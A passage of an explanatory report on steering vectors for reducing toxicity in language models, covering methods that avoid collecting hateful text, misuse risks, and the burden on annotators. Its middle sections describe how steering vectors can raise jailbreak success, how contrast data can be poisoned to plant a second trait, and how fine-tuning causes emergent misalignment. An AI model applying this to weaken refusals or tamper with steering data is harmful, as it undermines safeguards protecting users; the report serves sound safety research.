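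Human readers found a smaller improvement than the classifier measured. Four students compared 50 continuations from LM-Steer with continuations from ordinary GPT-2. They rated LM-Steer less toxic in 24.5 per cent of comparisons, GPT-2 less toxic in 19 per cent, and the rest as ties. With so small a sample, that gap could be due to chance, though Han and colleagues describe LM-Steer as significantly less toxic.

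They also moved a finished W from one model to others without using any more comments. They used 4,000 words that both models' vocabularies share to map one model's embeddings to the other's, then used that mapping to convert W. The converted versions brought two smaller GPT-2 models to about 0.31. One team can therefore work with hateful text once, and others can reuse the result on different models without seeing the text.

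*A Simple Yet Effective Method for Non-Refusing Context Relevant Fine-grained Safety Steering* (Ghosh, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2025) introduces SafeSteer, which still uses harmful text but doesn't need civil text to match it. For each category of harm, such as hate speech or terrorism, SafeSteer computes a separate difference of means between 1,500 unsafe examples and a set of safe examples on any subject. The unsafe examples come from BeaverTails, a collection of prompts and responses with safety labels.

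They also tried both kinds of civil text with CatQA, a collection of harmful questions. In one version, GPT-4 wrote harmless counterparts to each category's questions. In the other, the civil text was a general set of everyday instructions. The table gives their results for the category covering hate, harassment and violence. GPT-4 classified replies as safe or unsafe, and a separate model scored helpfulness on a scale of roughly 0 to 4.

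| Model | Civil text | Unsafe replies | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Matched | 80% → 65% | 0.66 → 0.28 |
| Llama-2-7B | General | 80% → 0% | 0.66 → 0.73 |
| Llama-3-8B | Matched | 92.5% → 0% | 0.96 → 0.52 |
| Llama-3-8B | General | 92.5% → 0% | 1.01 → 1.22 |

General instructions worked better than matched questions, which is surprising if the two sides of a contrast set should differ only in the hate. This may be because harmful questions and everyday instructions also differ in subject, so the vector also moves the model off the subject, and a reply about something else would count as safe. The helpfulness scores rose, which is some evidence against this explanation, but they are all too low to settle the matter.

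CatQA contains only questions, so these vectors came from requests for hateful or violent material, and nobody had to collect the material itself. With the BeaverTails examples, unsafe replies on hate speech fell from 57 to 32 per cent in Llama-2-7B and from 61 to 3 per cent in Llama-3-8B, though both models became somewhat less coherent. Ghosh and colleagues warn that the method is not reliable enough to be a system's only safeguard.

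### A sequence of offensive words

A sparse autoencoder reduces the hateful text to a handful of words. It is a small separate network that takes a model's activations apart. Its first half turns an activation x into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Its second half rebuilds the activation by adding up one fixed direction for each number in the list:

x ≈ b + h₁d₁ + h₂d₂ + h₃d₃ + …

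h₁ is the first number in the long list, d₁ is the direction that goes with it, and b is a constant offset. Each position in the list is a feature. The autoencoder is trained to rebuild activations accurately while using few features at a time. As a result, many features correspond to something a person can name, such as legal language or swearing. A feature's direction can serve as a steering vector. The training needs no toxicity labels, but someone still has to find which of the thousands of features respond to toxic text.

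Goyal, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Bad Tokens*, did this with published autoencoders for two small models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B. They fed in a sequence of profane, vulgar and derogatory terms and listed the features that activated most strongly and those that activated on the most tokens. They then read automatically generated descriptions of these features and discarded the irrelevant features, leaving three to eight per layer studied.

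Goyal and colleagues tested the features on 1,199 difficult openings from RealToxicityPrompts. Setting the toxic features to zero lowered GPT-2's average toxicity by about 0.14 and Gemma's by 0.05 to 0.08. Subtracting the direction of a single feature from every token lowered toxicity more. At high strengths, this brought GPT-2's toxicity close to zero, but almost none of its text was fluent. Gemma's toxicity fell to 0.11, and its fluency stayed about the same. They also tried subtracting the direction only where a toxic feature was active, which preserved more of GPT-2's fluency but generally removed less toxicity.

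Searching with a list of slurs is likely to find the features that respond to slurs. The polite bigotry in ToxiGen may involve other features, and finding those would probably require whole sentences. Larger autoencoders also make the search harder, because they split a broad feature into several narrower ones. When Goyal and colleagues used an autoencoder with 65,000 features instead of 16,000, this splitting made detoxification less effective.

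### Civil text alone

Jorgensen and colleagues built two vectors with no hateful text in the contrast set. They subtracted the average activation over 200 samples of general web text from the average activation over civil text, which removes the offset that all activations share and leaves a direction for civility.

For one vector, the civil text was comments from Jigsaw's collection that scored zero on toxicity and on six related labels. For the other, it was 500 short paragraphs of "loving" text written by GPT-3.5 from a two-sentence instruction. GPT-2 Small continued the first halves of 95 toxic comments with each vector added. Both vectors lowered toxicity, and the loving vector lowered it most, ahead of the vector computed from the words "love" and "hate".

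The sample continuations are less encouraging. With the loving vector, the model continued one obscene comment with repeated declarations of love and happiness, and many other continuations barely make sense. Jorgensen and colleagues chose the coefficients that minimised toxicity and did not measure fluency, so they may have steered more strongly than a usable system could. Steering towards love also steers away from hate only to the extent that the two are opposites in the model's activations. An assistant declining a bigoted request needs to be civil rather than affectionate.

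Unlike the loving vector, the vector built from civil comments still depended indirectly on hateful ones, because people had to read and label the whole collection to pick out the civil comments.

### A classifier in place of examples

*Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* dispenses with the contrast set and looks for a new direction for every prompt. Its method, TIDE, changes the embeddings of the prompt, which are the numbers that represent the user's words before the first layer. The model writes a continuation, and a classifier scores its toxicity. The program then adds a small random nudge to the embeddings, has the model write again, and scores the new text. After several nudges it estimates which way toxicity rises:

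g = average of [(toxicity after the nudge − toxicity before) / μ] × U

where U is the random direction of a nudge and μ is its size. The program then moves the embeddings a short distance against g. Suppose that the first continuation scores 0.8 and that a nudge of size 0.1 lowers the score to 0.7. The fraction is −1, so moving against g takes the embeddings further along the nudge that helped. TIDE typically repeats this fewer than four times. It stops once the score falls below 0.5, and it keeps the embeddings close to the originals so that the prompt doesn't drift into something else.

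The paper reports lower toxicity in four models, from GPT-2 Large to Llama 3.1-8B, and in most settings a better balance between toxicity and fluency than competing methods. These results are for text generated at low temperature, where the model nearly always picks its most probable next word. The method is also slow, because the model has to write several continuations for each one the user sees.

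The person who runs TIDE doesn't have to supply hateful text, but TIDE relies on a classifier that must be trained on it. The experiments used Perspective, which learned to score toxicity from comments that people had labelled, so hateful comments had already been collected for another purpose. A system that used TIDE would also need a working classifier at all times, and would need a different one once Perspective closes.

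### Hateful text that the model writes

A model that has learned to write toxic text can generate the examples itself. In *DESTEIN*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-2 Large write 10,000 passages without a prompt. They scored the passages with Perspective and used the 500 most toxic as the hateful half of the contrast set. GPT-4 then wrote the civil half by rephrasing each of these in respectful language while keeping its meaning.

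DeStein discards pairs in which the model assigned one version a much higher probability than the other, since these might differ in fluency as well as toxicity. It also puts a short cue before each text marking it as toxic or non-toxic. The vector is the average difference between the non-toxic and toxic activations, computed separately for each attention head. As the model generates text, DeStein adds the vector to every head, with more weight on heads where a probe is more accurate.

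On RealToxicityPrompts, this lowered GPT-2 Large's expected maximum toxicity from 0.557 to 0.203 and raised its perplexity from 27 to 38. It lowered the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2's toxicity probability from 0.56 to 0.19 and its MMLU accuracy from 55.7 to 53.0 per cent.

A smaller test on 100 prompts compared the model's own text with pairs from ParaDetox, an existing collection of toxic sentences and civil rewrites:

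| Contrast set | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own text, with matching rewrites | 0.203 | 0.04 | 39.4 |
| Model's own text, civil half unmatched | 0.216 | 0.07 | 41.6 |
| ParaDetox pairs | 0.327 | 0.19 | 32.1 |

The vector built from the model's own text reduced toxicity more than the one built from collected text. This may be because the model's toxic output has distinctive patterns that sentences from elsewhere capture less well. But the model's output was also more fluent with the ParaDetox vector, so that vector may have had a weaker effect overall, and a larger coefficient might have made up the difference. The test is also partly circular, since Perspective both chose the toxic passages and scored the results. The comparison is good evidence that collected text is unnecessary for this model, but weaker evidence that collected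 text is worse.

Matching the civil text to the hateful text made little difference here, as in the SafeSteer experiments. When the hateful text is distinctive enough, averaging may separate it from almost any comparison text.

### Persona vectors

DeStein samples random output and keeps the most toxic twentieth. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes an automated method that prompts a model for the unwanted behaviour directly. A person supplies only the name of a trait and a plain-language description. For hatefulness, the description might be "expresses contempt for people because of the group they belong to".

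A program turns the description into two kinds of prompt, one that elicits the trait from a model and one that elicits its opposite. The model writes answers under both kinds, so no one has to find examples of either. The persona vector is the difference between the model's activations during answers that show the trait and during answers that don't.

Anthropic tried this on two open models, Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mainly with three traits: evil, sycophancy, and making up facts. Both models had been trained as assistants, but they still produced answers evil enough to compute a vector from. Adding the evil vector made a model talk about unethical acts, which shows that the vector affects behaviour as well as tracking it. The experiments did not include hatefulness. The closest trait was politeness, one of four further traits tested. There is no obvious reason why a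 description of hatefulness would not work as well as the description of evil did.

A persona vector can also reduce the amount of harmful text people have to read. Anthropic used persona vectors to find conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of real chats, that would strengthen a trait in a model trained on them. A model trained on the conversations that scored highest for sycophancy became more sycophantic than one trained on randomly chosen conversations. The method also found some examples that neither people nor a language model judge had considered suspicious. A team with a large collection of comments could probably use a hatefulness vector in the same way to decide which ones a person needs to read.

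### Preventative steering

Fine-tuning can change a model's character in ways the developer did not intend. A model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, starts to behave badly in unrelated conversations, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Anthropic built datasets that cause such changes. Models trained on one of them, a set of mathematics problems with wrong answers, became more evil and sycophantic and made up more facts.

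Anthropic first subtracted the persona vector from the fine-tuned model's activations while it generated text. This reversed the change in character but also lowered the model's score on MMLU. Anthropic therefore tried preventative steering, which adds the unwanted vector to the model's activations during fine-tuning and stops adding it when training ends.

To see why this works, suppose that the activations have to move 3 units along the evil vector before the model fits a set of bad examples. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights until they supply all 3 units, and the finished model keeps that change. If the researchers add the 3 units from outside during training, the weights don't have to change in the evil direction for the model to fit the examples. Once the researchers stop adding the vector, the model is as evil as it was before training, but it has still learned whatever else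 was in the examples. If they added only 2 units, the weights would learn the remaining 1, and if they added 5, the weights would learn −2, making the model less evil than it was before training.

Real training is more complicated, because a trait need not lie along one direction and many layers change at once. But Anthropic gives essentially the same explanation, that the model no longer has to adjust its own personality to fit the data. In the experiments, preventative steering limited the traits on data that would otherwise have produced them, with "little-to-no degradation" on MMLU. It probably preserves the model's abilities because no steering is applied when people use the finished model. However, MMLU tests knowledge and would not reveal every side effect, such as a model becoming worse at recognising hostility in someone else's message.

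Anthropic calls the method loosely analogous to a vaccine, because a dose of evil makes the model more resilient to evil training data. The analogy holds in that the dose has to come before or during the exposure and protects against one particular trait. But a vaccine works by causing a response that the body retains after the vaccine has gone, whereas preventative steering works because the model does not respond. The explanation gives no reason to expect any protection to remain once the vector is switched off.

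Researchers could tell these two accounts apart by fine-tuning a model with preventative steering, then training it on a second set of bad examples with no vector added. If the method works like a vaccine, the model should resist the second set better than a model that was never steered. If the vector protects the model only while it is added, the two models should change by about the same amount.

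Preventative steering doesn't support the exposure argument, though the analogy could also mislead someone into thinking it does. The vector adds no hateful text to the training data and teaches the model nothing about what hate looks like. It offers a safer way to fine-tune on hateful text for some other purpose. For example, a team training a model to moderate comments might use it to keep the model from picking up the tone of the comments it is trained on.

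### What people still have to collect

For models like these, researchers can find a toxicity direction without collecting a hateful dataset. DeStein did so with text from the model itself, and persona vectors extend the approach to any trait that a person can describe and the model can act out. But a model can write only the kinds of hate it has already learned, so its examples will lack recent slurs and coded phrases, and they will probably be poor in languages it knows badly. To fill these gaps, researchers would have to collect real examples, though the LM-Steer results suggest that a few dozen might be enough for a first attempt.

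Testing a vector is harder without collected text. DeStein and the autoencoder experiments took their test prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, and Jorgensen and colleagues used real toxic comments. The classifiers that scored the results also learned from labelled comments. A team could have a model write both the text for building the vector and the test prompts, but both would then have the same gaps, such as a slur the model had never learned.

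Withholding a machine-written contrast set protects very little unless the team also withholds its method, and variants of the method are already public. If a paper describes the prompts and the model is open, a reader can generate a new set of hateful text in an afternoon. The sentences will differ from the originals, but the resulting vector should point in nearly the same direction. The prompts are also easy to replace, since the persona method needs only a description of the trait. A collection of real posts is different, because no method can reproduce what particular people wrote or the labels that annotators gave it.

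## Steering experiments: how far the same vector or data can cause harm

Anyone can reverse the sign of a safety vector, but how much harm the reversed vector can do has to be measured. Papers on steering often acknowledge possible misuse in an ethics statement without measuring it. Measuring it requires applying the vector in the harmful direction, scoring the output, and checking whether the text is still coherent enough to hurt anyone.

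### Steering safety-trained models toward toxicity

In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026) steered 13 open models while the models summarised chat conversations, news articles and scientific papers. The models had 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, and all had gone through safety training. For each model, they computed a toxicity vector from 100 pairs of hostile and civil texts written by Claude 3 Sonnet. They made similar vectors for sentiment, topic and reading difficulty.

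The toxicity vector did almost nothing until the coefficient was high, whereas the other vectors worked at moderate strength. At high coefficients, the summaries tended to collapse into repeated toxic words, which would be poor material for harassment or propaganda. In the smallest Llama model, the stronger of two settings raised the sentiment score from −0.08 to 0.79 on a scale from −1 to 1. The same setting raised the toxicity score only from 0.00 to 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the writing got worse.

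Braun and colleagues attribute this to safety training. That is plausible, but they had no models without safety training for comparison. The task may also explain part of the result, because an instruction to summarise a news article leaves little room for insults. When the prompt also asked for toxic language, the vector and prompt together produced toxic summaries without a complete breakdown in quality. In one of the smaller Llama models, neither the prompt nor a moderate-strength vector had a strong effect alone.

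The dialogues of Lyu and colleagues fit this pattern. They steered a model to rewrite only messages from the abuser that already contained accusations, threats or manipulation. The context was therefore hostile before steering, which may help explain why steering raised the dialogues' toxicity so much. They also used three levels of steering strength, matched to the seriousness of each event. A toxicity vector can therefore produce readable abuse at graded levels of severity when the surrounding text is already hostile.

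Braun and colleagues also found that larger models stayed coherent at steering strengths that broke smaller ones. If reversed vectors are hard to misuse because they make models incoherent, that protection may weaken as open models grow, though the finding covers steering in general and not toxicity alone. Strong steering toward negative sentiment also led models to invent bad details that were not in the source. A toxicity score would miss these details, even though a false accusation in polite language can do more damage than an insult.

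The experiment provides little evidence about whether subtracting the vector protects against toxicity, because the summaries contained almost none to begin with.

### Directors' personas

In *Creative Collision*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) make a stronger claim for safety training. They conclude that alignment training, the later training that makes a model helpful and harmless, also makes it harder to steer toward morally dark content, so such steering needs much larger coefficients than benign steering does. They computed two vectors for one open model with 14 billion parameters, one from 100 passages linked to Steven Spielberg's films, which they treat as optimistic, and one from 100 passages linked to Martin Scorsese's, which they treat as morally dark. They then added the two vectors in different proportions while the model wrote short scenes about a moral choice.

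A classifier trained to tell the directors apart gave a probability of 0.97 that the scene was in Spielberg's style, even when Scorsese's vector made up three-quarters of the mixture. With Scorsese's vector alone, the probability was 0.49. Sahoo and Shenk suggest that the web text used in pretraining leans toward optimistic stories and that alignment training strengthens this tendency.

Their other measurements don't support the claim about coefficients. When they steered one layer at a time, the two vectors had their largest effects at the same layer and moved the moral tone score by nearly equal amounts, −0.50 for Scorsese and +0.47 for Spielberg. At the highest coefficient, perplexity reached about 28 with Spielberg's optimistic vector and 20 with Scorsese's dark one, so the optimistic vector damaged the writing more. If the model resisted dark content, the dark vector should have done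 more damage.

The classifier's labels are also weak evidence, because it learned from excerpts of ten films and may assign any scene without gangsters to Spielberg. Since the two directors' vectors were of equal length, a mix of them must be equally similar to both at exactly half and half. Sahoo and Shenk instead report that this happens when Scorsese's share is about 40 per cent, and treat it as a further sign of Spielberg's dominance. Without an untuned model for comparison, the experiment can't show what alignment training contributes. The summarisation results are better evidence of resistance, and they concern toxicity itself.

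### Directions that work in reverse

Both experiments assume that adding a vector computed from bad text pushes the model toward writing such text. In *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026) found directions that do the opposite. They computed a difference of means for individual attention heads and tested how well each vector detected its trait. Their measure is the chance that a random text with the trait scores higher along the vector than a random text without it, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

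One vector for wealth-seeking in Qwen 2.5 14B scored 0.97, yet adding it made the model less likely to choose wealth-seeking answers, and subtracting it made the model more likely to. A thermostat behaves similarly. Its sensor detects warmth accurately, but warming the sensor makes the room colder because the system turns the heating off.

Torop and colleagues found such inverted vectors in all 15 combinations of three models and five traits. Inversion is therefore widespread, but they selected only the three clearest vectors in each combination, so the results don't show how common it is among all vectors. Adding an ordinary vector made later heads respond as though the trait were present, while adding an inverted one made them respond as though it were absent. This response identified the type of vector with 81 per cent accuracy before the model generated any text. Torop and colleagues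 treat the response as a symptom and do not settle what causes inversion.

They then used the response to decide which vectors' signs to flip. This correction improved inference-time intervention in 27 of 30 experiments, by 0.9 to 138 per cent.

None of the five traits was toxicity, but the 4chan experiment also used inference-time intervention, which lets in inverted vectors because it chooses heads by how well they detect a trait. If some of the chosen toxicity heads were inverted, subtracting their vectors would have had the opposite of the intended effect. Adding them to make a model more hateful would backfire in the same way. The labels on a contrast set don't show which sign is safe, so a careful team has to test both on the model's output. It is less clear how far this applies to vectors added to a whole layer, because Torop and colleagues studied only individual heads.

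### Side effects on refusals

A steering vector can also do harm when someone uses it as intended. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from the one behind the 4chan experiment, audited vectors for nine traits, none of them refusal itself, in six models. It measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers in a harmful way. Depending on the trait, steering raised this rate by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50.

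Those are the extremes. The table shows the average size of the change, up or down, across all traits and coefficients in a related part of the audit. An "attack" is a request worded to get around the model's refusals, and the figures are for whichever of two kinds gave the larger average. The last column shows the effect of a correction to the vectors.

| Model | Plain requests | Attack | Attack, corrected vectors |
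|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | 3.7 points | 3.3 points | 2.5 points |
| Llama 7B | 1.5 | 4.9 | 3.7 |
| Gemma 7B | 4.2 | 5.6 | 4.7 |
| Qwen 7B | 2.9 | 13.5 | 11.2 |
| Qwen 14B | 3.3 | 20.6 | 17.4 |
| Qwen 32B | 2.2 | 17.9 | 14.5 |

Steering had a small average effect on plain requests and a much larger effect when the prompt also worked against the model's safety training, especially in the larger Qwen models. In the summarisation experiment, the vector also had the largest effect when the prompt encouraged the same behaviour.

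Li and colleagues trace the effect to a refusal direction in the model's activations. They computed this direction as the difference between the mean activations for harmful and harmless requests, and measured how far each steering vector pointed along it. Vectors pointing against it raised the attack success rate, and vectors pointing along it lowered the rate. For one kind of attack, this overlap accounted for at least 85 per cent of the variation in success rate between vectors in every model except the smallest. There were only nine vectors per model, but the relationship also appeared with plain requests and the other kind of attack.

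The correction removes the overlap. If v is the steering vector and r is the refusal direction with length 1, the corrected vector is

v′ = v − (v · r)r

Suppose v is (3, 4) and the refusal direction r is (1, 0). Subtracting v from an activation moves it 3 units away from refusal. The overlap v · r is 3, so the corrected vector is (3, 4) − (3, 0) = (0, 4), and subtracting that instead leaves the activation's position along r unchanged.

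The correction reduced the changes in attack success by only about 15 to 25 per cent in most models. The overlap predicts well which vectors will affect safety, but removing it leaves most of the effect in place. Li and colleagues suggest that this may be because refusal depends on several directions, or because later layers rebuild the part that the correction removed.

The trait closest to hate in the audit was opposition to LGBTQ rights. Adding the vector for this trait lowered attack success and made the Qwen models refuse more harmless requests. Subtracting vectors instead of adding them roughly reversed their effects. So a team that subtracted this vector to make a model less prejudiced would probably also make it more willing to answer other kinds of harmful requests.

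The same could be true of a vector built from hateful text. Safety training teaches models to refuse hateful requests, so the direction for hatefulness may partly overlap with the direction for refusal. The audit did not test a toxicity vector, but the possibility is serious enough that a team should measure refusals before and after steering. General ability tests would be a poor substitute because, in most of the models, steering changed general knowledge scores by less than 5 points even while it changed how the models handled harmful requests.

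### Corrupted contrast sets

Someone who wants to cause harm could also tamper with the text that other people use to compute their vectors. In *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) tested how much tampering steering can withstand. They used three open models and six traits, including power-seeking and resistance to correction but not hate. They built each vector from 800 pairs of answers and corrupted a growing share of the pairs. Steering mostly still worked when 10 to 20 per cent of the data was corrupted, but its behaviour could change sharply beyond that.

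The effect depended on the kind of corruption. Replacing examples with random characters made little difference. Swapping the labels within pairs did more damage, and the difference of means shows why. If a random share p of the pairs has its labels swapped, the expected vector is

(1 − 2p)v

If 20 per cent of the labels are wrong, the vector keeps its direction and 60 per cent of its length. If 40 per cent are wrong, it keeps 20 per cent of its length. Anderson and colleagues observed roughly this pattern, and their vector shrank much more than it turned. A larger coefficient can make up for most of the lost length. This is reassuring for anyone who works with labelled comments, because annotators often disagree about what counts as hateful.

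The reassurance covers only random mistakes. The most damaging corruption replaced some pairs with examples of a different trait. If a share q of the pairs comes from a second trait with vector w, the result is

(1 − q)v + qw

At 20 per cent, the vector becomes 0.8v + 0.2w. It still steers the intended trait, but it also pushes the model along w, a quarter as far as along v if the two vectors are the same length. A user who tested only the intended trait might never notice. But in a minority of the experiments with the two larger models, the second trait did not appear.

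Consistent labelling errors could have a similar effect without any attacker. If annotators often marked harmless comments in one dialect as toxic, the vector would partly encode the dialect, and subtracting the vector would steer the model away from using it. Anderson and colleagues did not test this case, but the effect follows from the same arithmetic.

The defence replaced the ordinary average with a robust one, the Lee–Valiant estimator, which finds the centre of the activations, gives less weight to examples far from it, and averages again. This made almost no difference on clean data. It repaired most of the damage from random text and swapped labels until about 40 per cent of the data was corrupt. It also reduced the influence of a second trait that pointed roughly the opposite way from the first.

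The defence was unreliable when the two traits were similar. In one test, Anderson and colleagues corrupted data on wealth-seeking with examples of power-seeking. The estimator treated uncorrupted examples as outliers, and the resulting vector pointed further toward power-seeking than the ordinary average did. Most other robust averages did little better than the ordinary one, and using ten times as much data did not solve the problem. Hateful text might be vulnerable in the same way, because an attacker could insert examples of something close to hate, such as criticism of a government.

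### What a misuser needs

A steering vector is specific to the model and layer it was computed from. Another model may have activations of a different size, and even if the sizes match, the same direction may not represent the same thing. LM-Steer can convert between models, but the conversion takes extra work. The contrast set is much easier to reuse with another model. Braun and colleagues used one set of 100 pairs to make toxicity vectors for all 13 of their models.

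An inexact copy of a withheld vector, rebuilt from similar text, can still steer a model. When Anderson and colleagues rotated vectors away from their original direction, steering weakened as the angle grew but still worked across a range of angles.

To use a published vector, someone must be able to change the model's activations, which generally means running the model themselves. People who use a commercial chatbot only send and receive text, so they can't use the vector to change what the chatbot writes unless the company offers control over activations. Lyu and colleagues generated their dialogues with GPT-5.2, which outsiders can use only as a service, but for the steering step they needed a model whose activations they could change.

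Someone with that access can also produce hateful text by prompting the model or by fine-tuning it on hateful posts, as the maker of one chatbot did. A vector's marginal risk depends on how much it adds to these methods, which the steering experiments only partly show. In the summarisation study, prompting and steering together produced more toxicity than either alone, but the study included no comparison with a model fine-tuned on hateful text.

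Steering requires access to the model, but tampering with the data used to compute a vector does not. A company that computes a vector from the corrupted data will apply it on its own servers, and the unwanted trait would then reach customers who can see only the text.

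## Who bears the cost of collecting and labelling hateful text

A toxicity vector takes minutes to compute, but people have usually spent far longer reading and labelling the text used to build it. The labels come either from annotators, who are paid to read texts and mark the hateful ones, or from a classifier trained on annotators' earlier work. The text also affects the people who wrote the posts and the people the posts attack, none of whom ever see the project. These burdens arise even if the team publishes nothing.

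### Labelling text for OpenAI in Nairobi

The best-documented case involved a classifier, not a steering vector. In November 2021 OpenAI began sending tens of thousands of passages to Sama, a San Francisco outsourcing firm with an office in Nairobi. OpenAI wanted labelled examples of hate speech, violence and sexual abuse to train a tool that would detect such text in ChatGPT's output and in future training data. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023) draws on hundreds of pages of internal documents and interviews with four of the roughly three dozen workers.

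The workers took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour, while OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour for their work. Of the four workers who described the job, three said they had to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, which left two to four minutes for each. Some passages were well over 1,000 words long. All four said the work had scarred them mentally, and one had recurring visions after reading a description of sexual abuse. They had a right to counselling but said the sessions were unhelpful and, because of pressure to be productive, rare.

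Sama disputed much of this. It said the workload was 70 passages a shift, the pay was $1.46 to $3.74 an hour after tax, and workers could see a therapist individually at any time. OpenAI said it had set no productivity targets and had understood that workers could opt out without penalty.

The evidence on pay is fairly strong because payslips and contracts support it. Four anonymous interviews can't show how common the psychological harm was. The most detailed account concerns sexual abuse, which a separate team handled, so the case is weaker evidence about the effects of reading insults. Richard Mathenge, who also labelled text on the project, told TIME that he and his colleagues "were dealing with serious trauma". In 2023 he and about 150 other African workers voted to form a union.

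Sama cancelled the work in February 2022, eight months early, after OpenAI asked it to collect images, some of them illegal, for a separate project. The cancellation also hurt the labellers it was supposed to protect. Most moved to lower-paid work and lost a monthly bonus of about $70 for handling explicit material, and others lost their jobs. One labeller recalled telling managers that the work had been how they provided for their families.

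### Lawsuits and liquidation

Sama stopped labelling text and moderating content in early 2023 but kept labelling other data for Meta. In April 2026 Meta ended a major contract and Sama gave notice of 1,108 layoffs, according to the Associated Press's *Former Meta contractor Sama to lay off more than 1,000 workers* (2026). By November Sama was winding down, Perrigo (2026) reported in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*.

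Former Facebook moderators, rather than the workers who labelled text for OpenAI, brought the main lawsuit. Radio Generation's *184 former Facebook moderators take Meta labour dispute to court* (2026) lists accusations including forced labour, unfair dismissal and intentional harm to mental health. Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled in September 2024 that Meta could face such claims in Kenya, and the case was before the employment court again in October 2026. The court has not yet decided whether the claims are true.

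*Court Backs Facebook Moderators in Case Against Meta, Sama*, an allAfrica article, mainly reports an order for a Meta director to appear for cross-examination, although its headline suggests a victory. One former moderator says in the article that the group still receives no mental health care. Meta argues that Sama was the employer. Because Sama is in liquidation, the moderators' chance of collecting the $1.6 billion they seek probably depends on the court rejecting that argument.

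The moderators watched videos of killings and child abuse, so their experience is a poor guide to the effects of reading hateful comments. Their contracts are more comparable to those of people who label text. *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* (Arends, 2026) describes work passing through several layers of companies, which leaves workers unsure whom to hold responsible. Joan Kinyua, president of the Data Labelers' Association, told Arends that direct employment by Meta would bring better pay and protection from harm. A research team that buys labels through a platform is just as far removed from the people who read the text.

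### What studies of annotators have found

*An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) reports finding no earlier work on how frequent exposure to hate speech affects annotators' well-being. It relies on related evidence, such as studies that link constant exposure to hate speech with low self-esteem and symptoms of trauma. It also cites the DSM-5, the main American psychiatric diagnostic manual, which recognises that repeated indirect exposure to traumatic events can cause post-traumatic stress disorder. That criterion fits graphic accounts of violence better than it fits insults.

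Google DeepMind's researchers collected more direct evidence by surveying the people who rated text for toxicity for *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021). *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) reports that 62.3 per cent of these raters said the work had a larger negative effect on their well-being than labelling other language data. The raters had done both kinds of work, so they could compare the two. The figure doesn't show how severe the effect was or how long it lasted, and it may be too low if the people who minded most had already opted out.

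The raters already had most of the usual protections. An ethics committee had reviewed the study, and the hour of training included a module on well-being. They earned an hourly wage instead of a fee per item, could divide their time between toxic and harmless tasks, and could leave the project. Most still found the work worse than other labelling.

*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* found less reported harm among its own annotators. They could read a conversation before deciding whether to rate it, and they checked it against both harm-related and ordinary rules. The researchers suggest that being able to decline and having a mix of rules helped, but they did not test this, and the two studies used different people and tasks.

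Other annotators on that project had to provoke the system into breaking its rules. One commented, "I do feel bad for some of the negative things I said". Writing the hateful half of a contrast set may therefore distress people in a different way than collecting it would.

### Limits, pay and the right to stop

Some projects now limit how much annotators read. *HarmPot* (2024), which labelled social media posts for their potential to cause harm offline, allowed each annotator at most 200 texts a week. The workers in Nairobi described reading roughly 200 in a single shift. *HarmPot* also arranged counselling and held a compulsory weekly meeting for annotators to discuss what they had read. Its researchers avoided crowdsourcing and outside annotation firms to make sure these measures were in place.

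For *Decoding the Underlying Meaning of Multimodal Hateful Memes* (2023), Hee, Chong and Lee had annotators acknowledge that they would see hateful content, limited their weekly work, checked on them regularly and advised them to stop if they felt overwhelmed. For *Directed Social Regard* (2026), a study of how online texts support or attack people, four part-time workers signed consent forms and earned $15 an hour. Each worked about 20 hours a week for eight weeks, so their wages came to roughly $9,600 in total. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour, not far below that rate, but most of it did not reach the labellers as pay. Sama said it also covered infrastructure, benefits and supervisors.

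Many projects don't report whether they paid annotators or gave them emotional support. *Toxic language detection* (2023), a review of Arabic datasets, found only five works that mentioned payment and two that mentioned emotional support. Others may have provided both without reporting it, but later users of the data can't tell.

There is little evidence that the protections work. *NLP for Counterspeech against Hate* (2024), a survey of research on replying to hateful posts, claims that simple precautions are "enough to safeguard the annotators' mental health": explaining the purpose of the work, limiting it to three hours a day, taking breaks and holding meetings. The DeepMind survey gives reason to doubt this. Researchers could test the claim by randomly assigning annotators to different daily limits and asking about their well-being during the work and some months later.

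These rules are for hired annotators, although researchers often read the same material, as they did for ToxiGen. *HarmPot* comes closest to covering researchers, because other members of the project joined the weekly meetings.

A steering vector requires much less reading than a classifier does. Under *HarmPot*'s limit, one person could check the 100 hostile texts in the contrast set of Braun and colleagues within a week. The 1,500 unsafe examples behind each SafeSteer vector would take seven and a half weeks. Jigsaw's 2 million comments would take one person 10,000 weeks, or more than 190 years, to read once. Most of the human burden behind a vector therefore comes from the large collections that researchers reuse and the classifiers trained on them. Reusing a collection adds no new labelling, but the team still benefits from work whose conditions it may know nothing about.

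### The people who wrote the posts

Researchers usually take real posts without asking the people who wrote them. For example, *Outcome-Constrained Large Language Models for Countering Hate Speech* (Hong, Blanco and colleagues, 2024) used comments from 39 Reddit communities likely to contain abuse. Getting consent would be difficult because many people who write hateful posts would refuse or never reply. Those who agreed might also write differently from the rest.

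Someone who posts abuse in public arguably has a weak claim to control its use in research on preventing abuse, but the data also involves other people. A hateful post may name a private person who had no part in publishing it. The civil half of the contrast set comes from people who did nothing wrong, and the hateful half may include harmless comments that an annotator misread.

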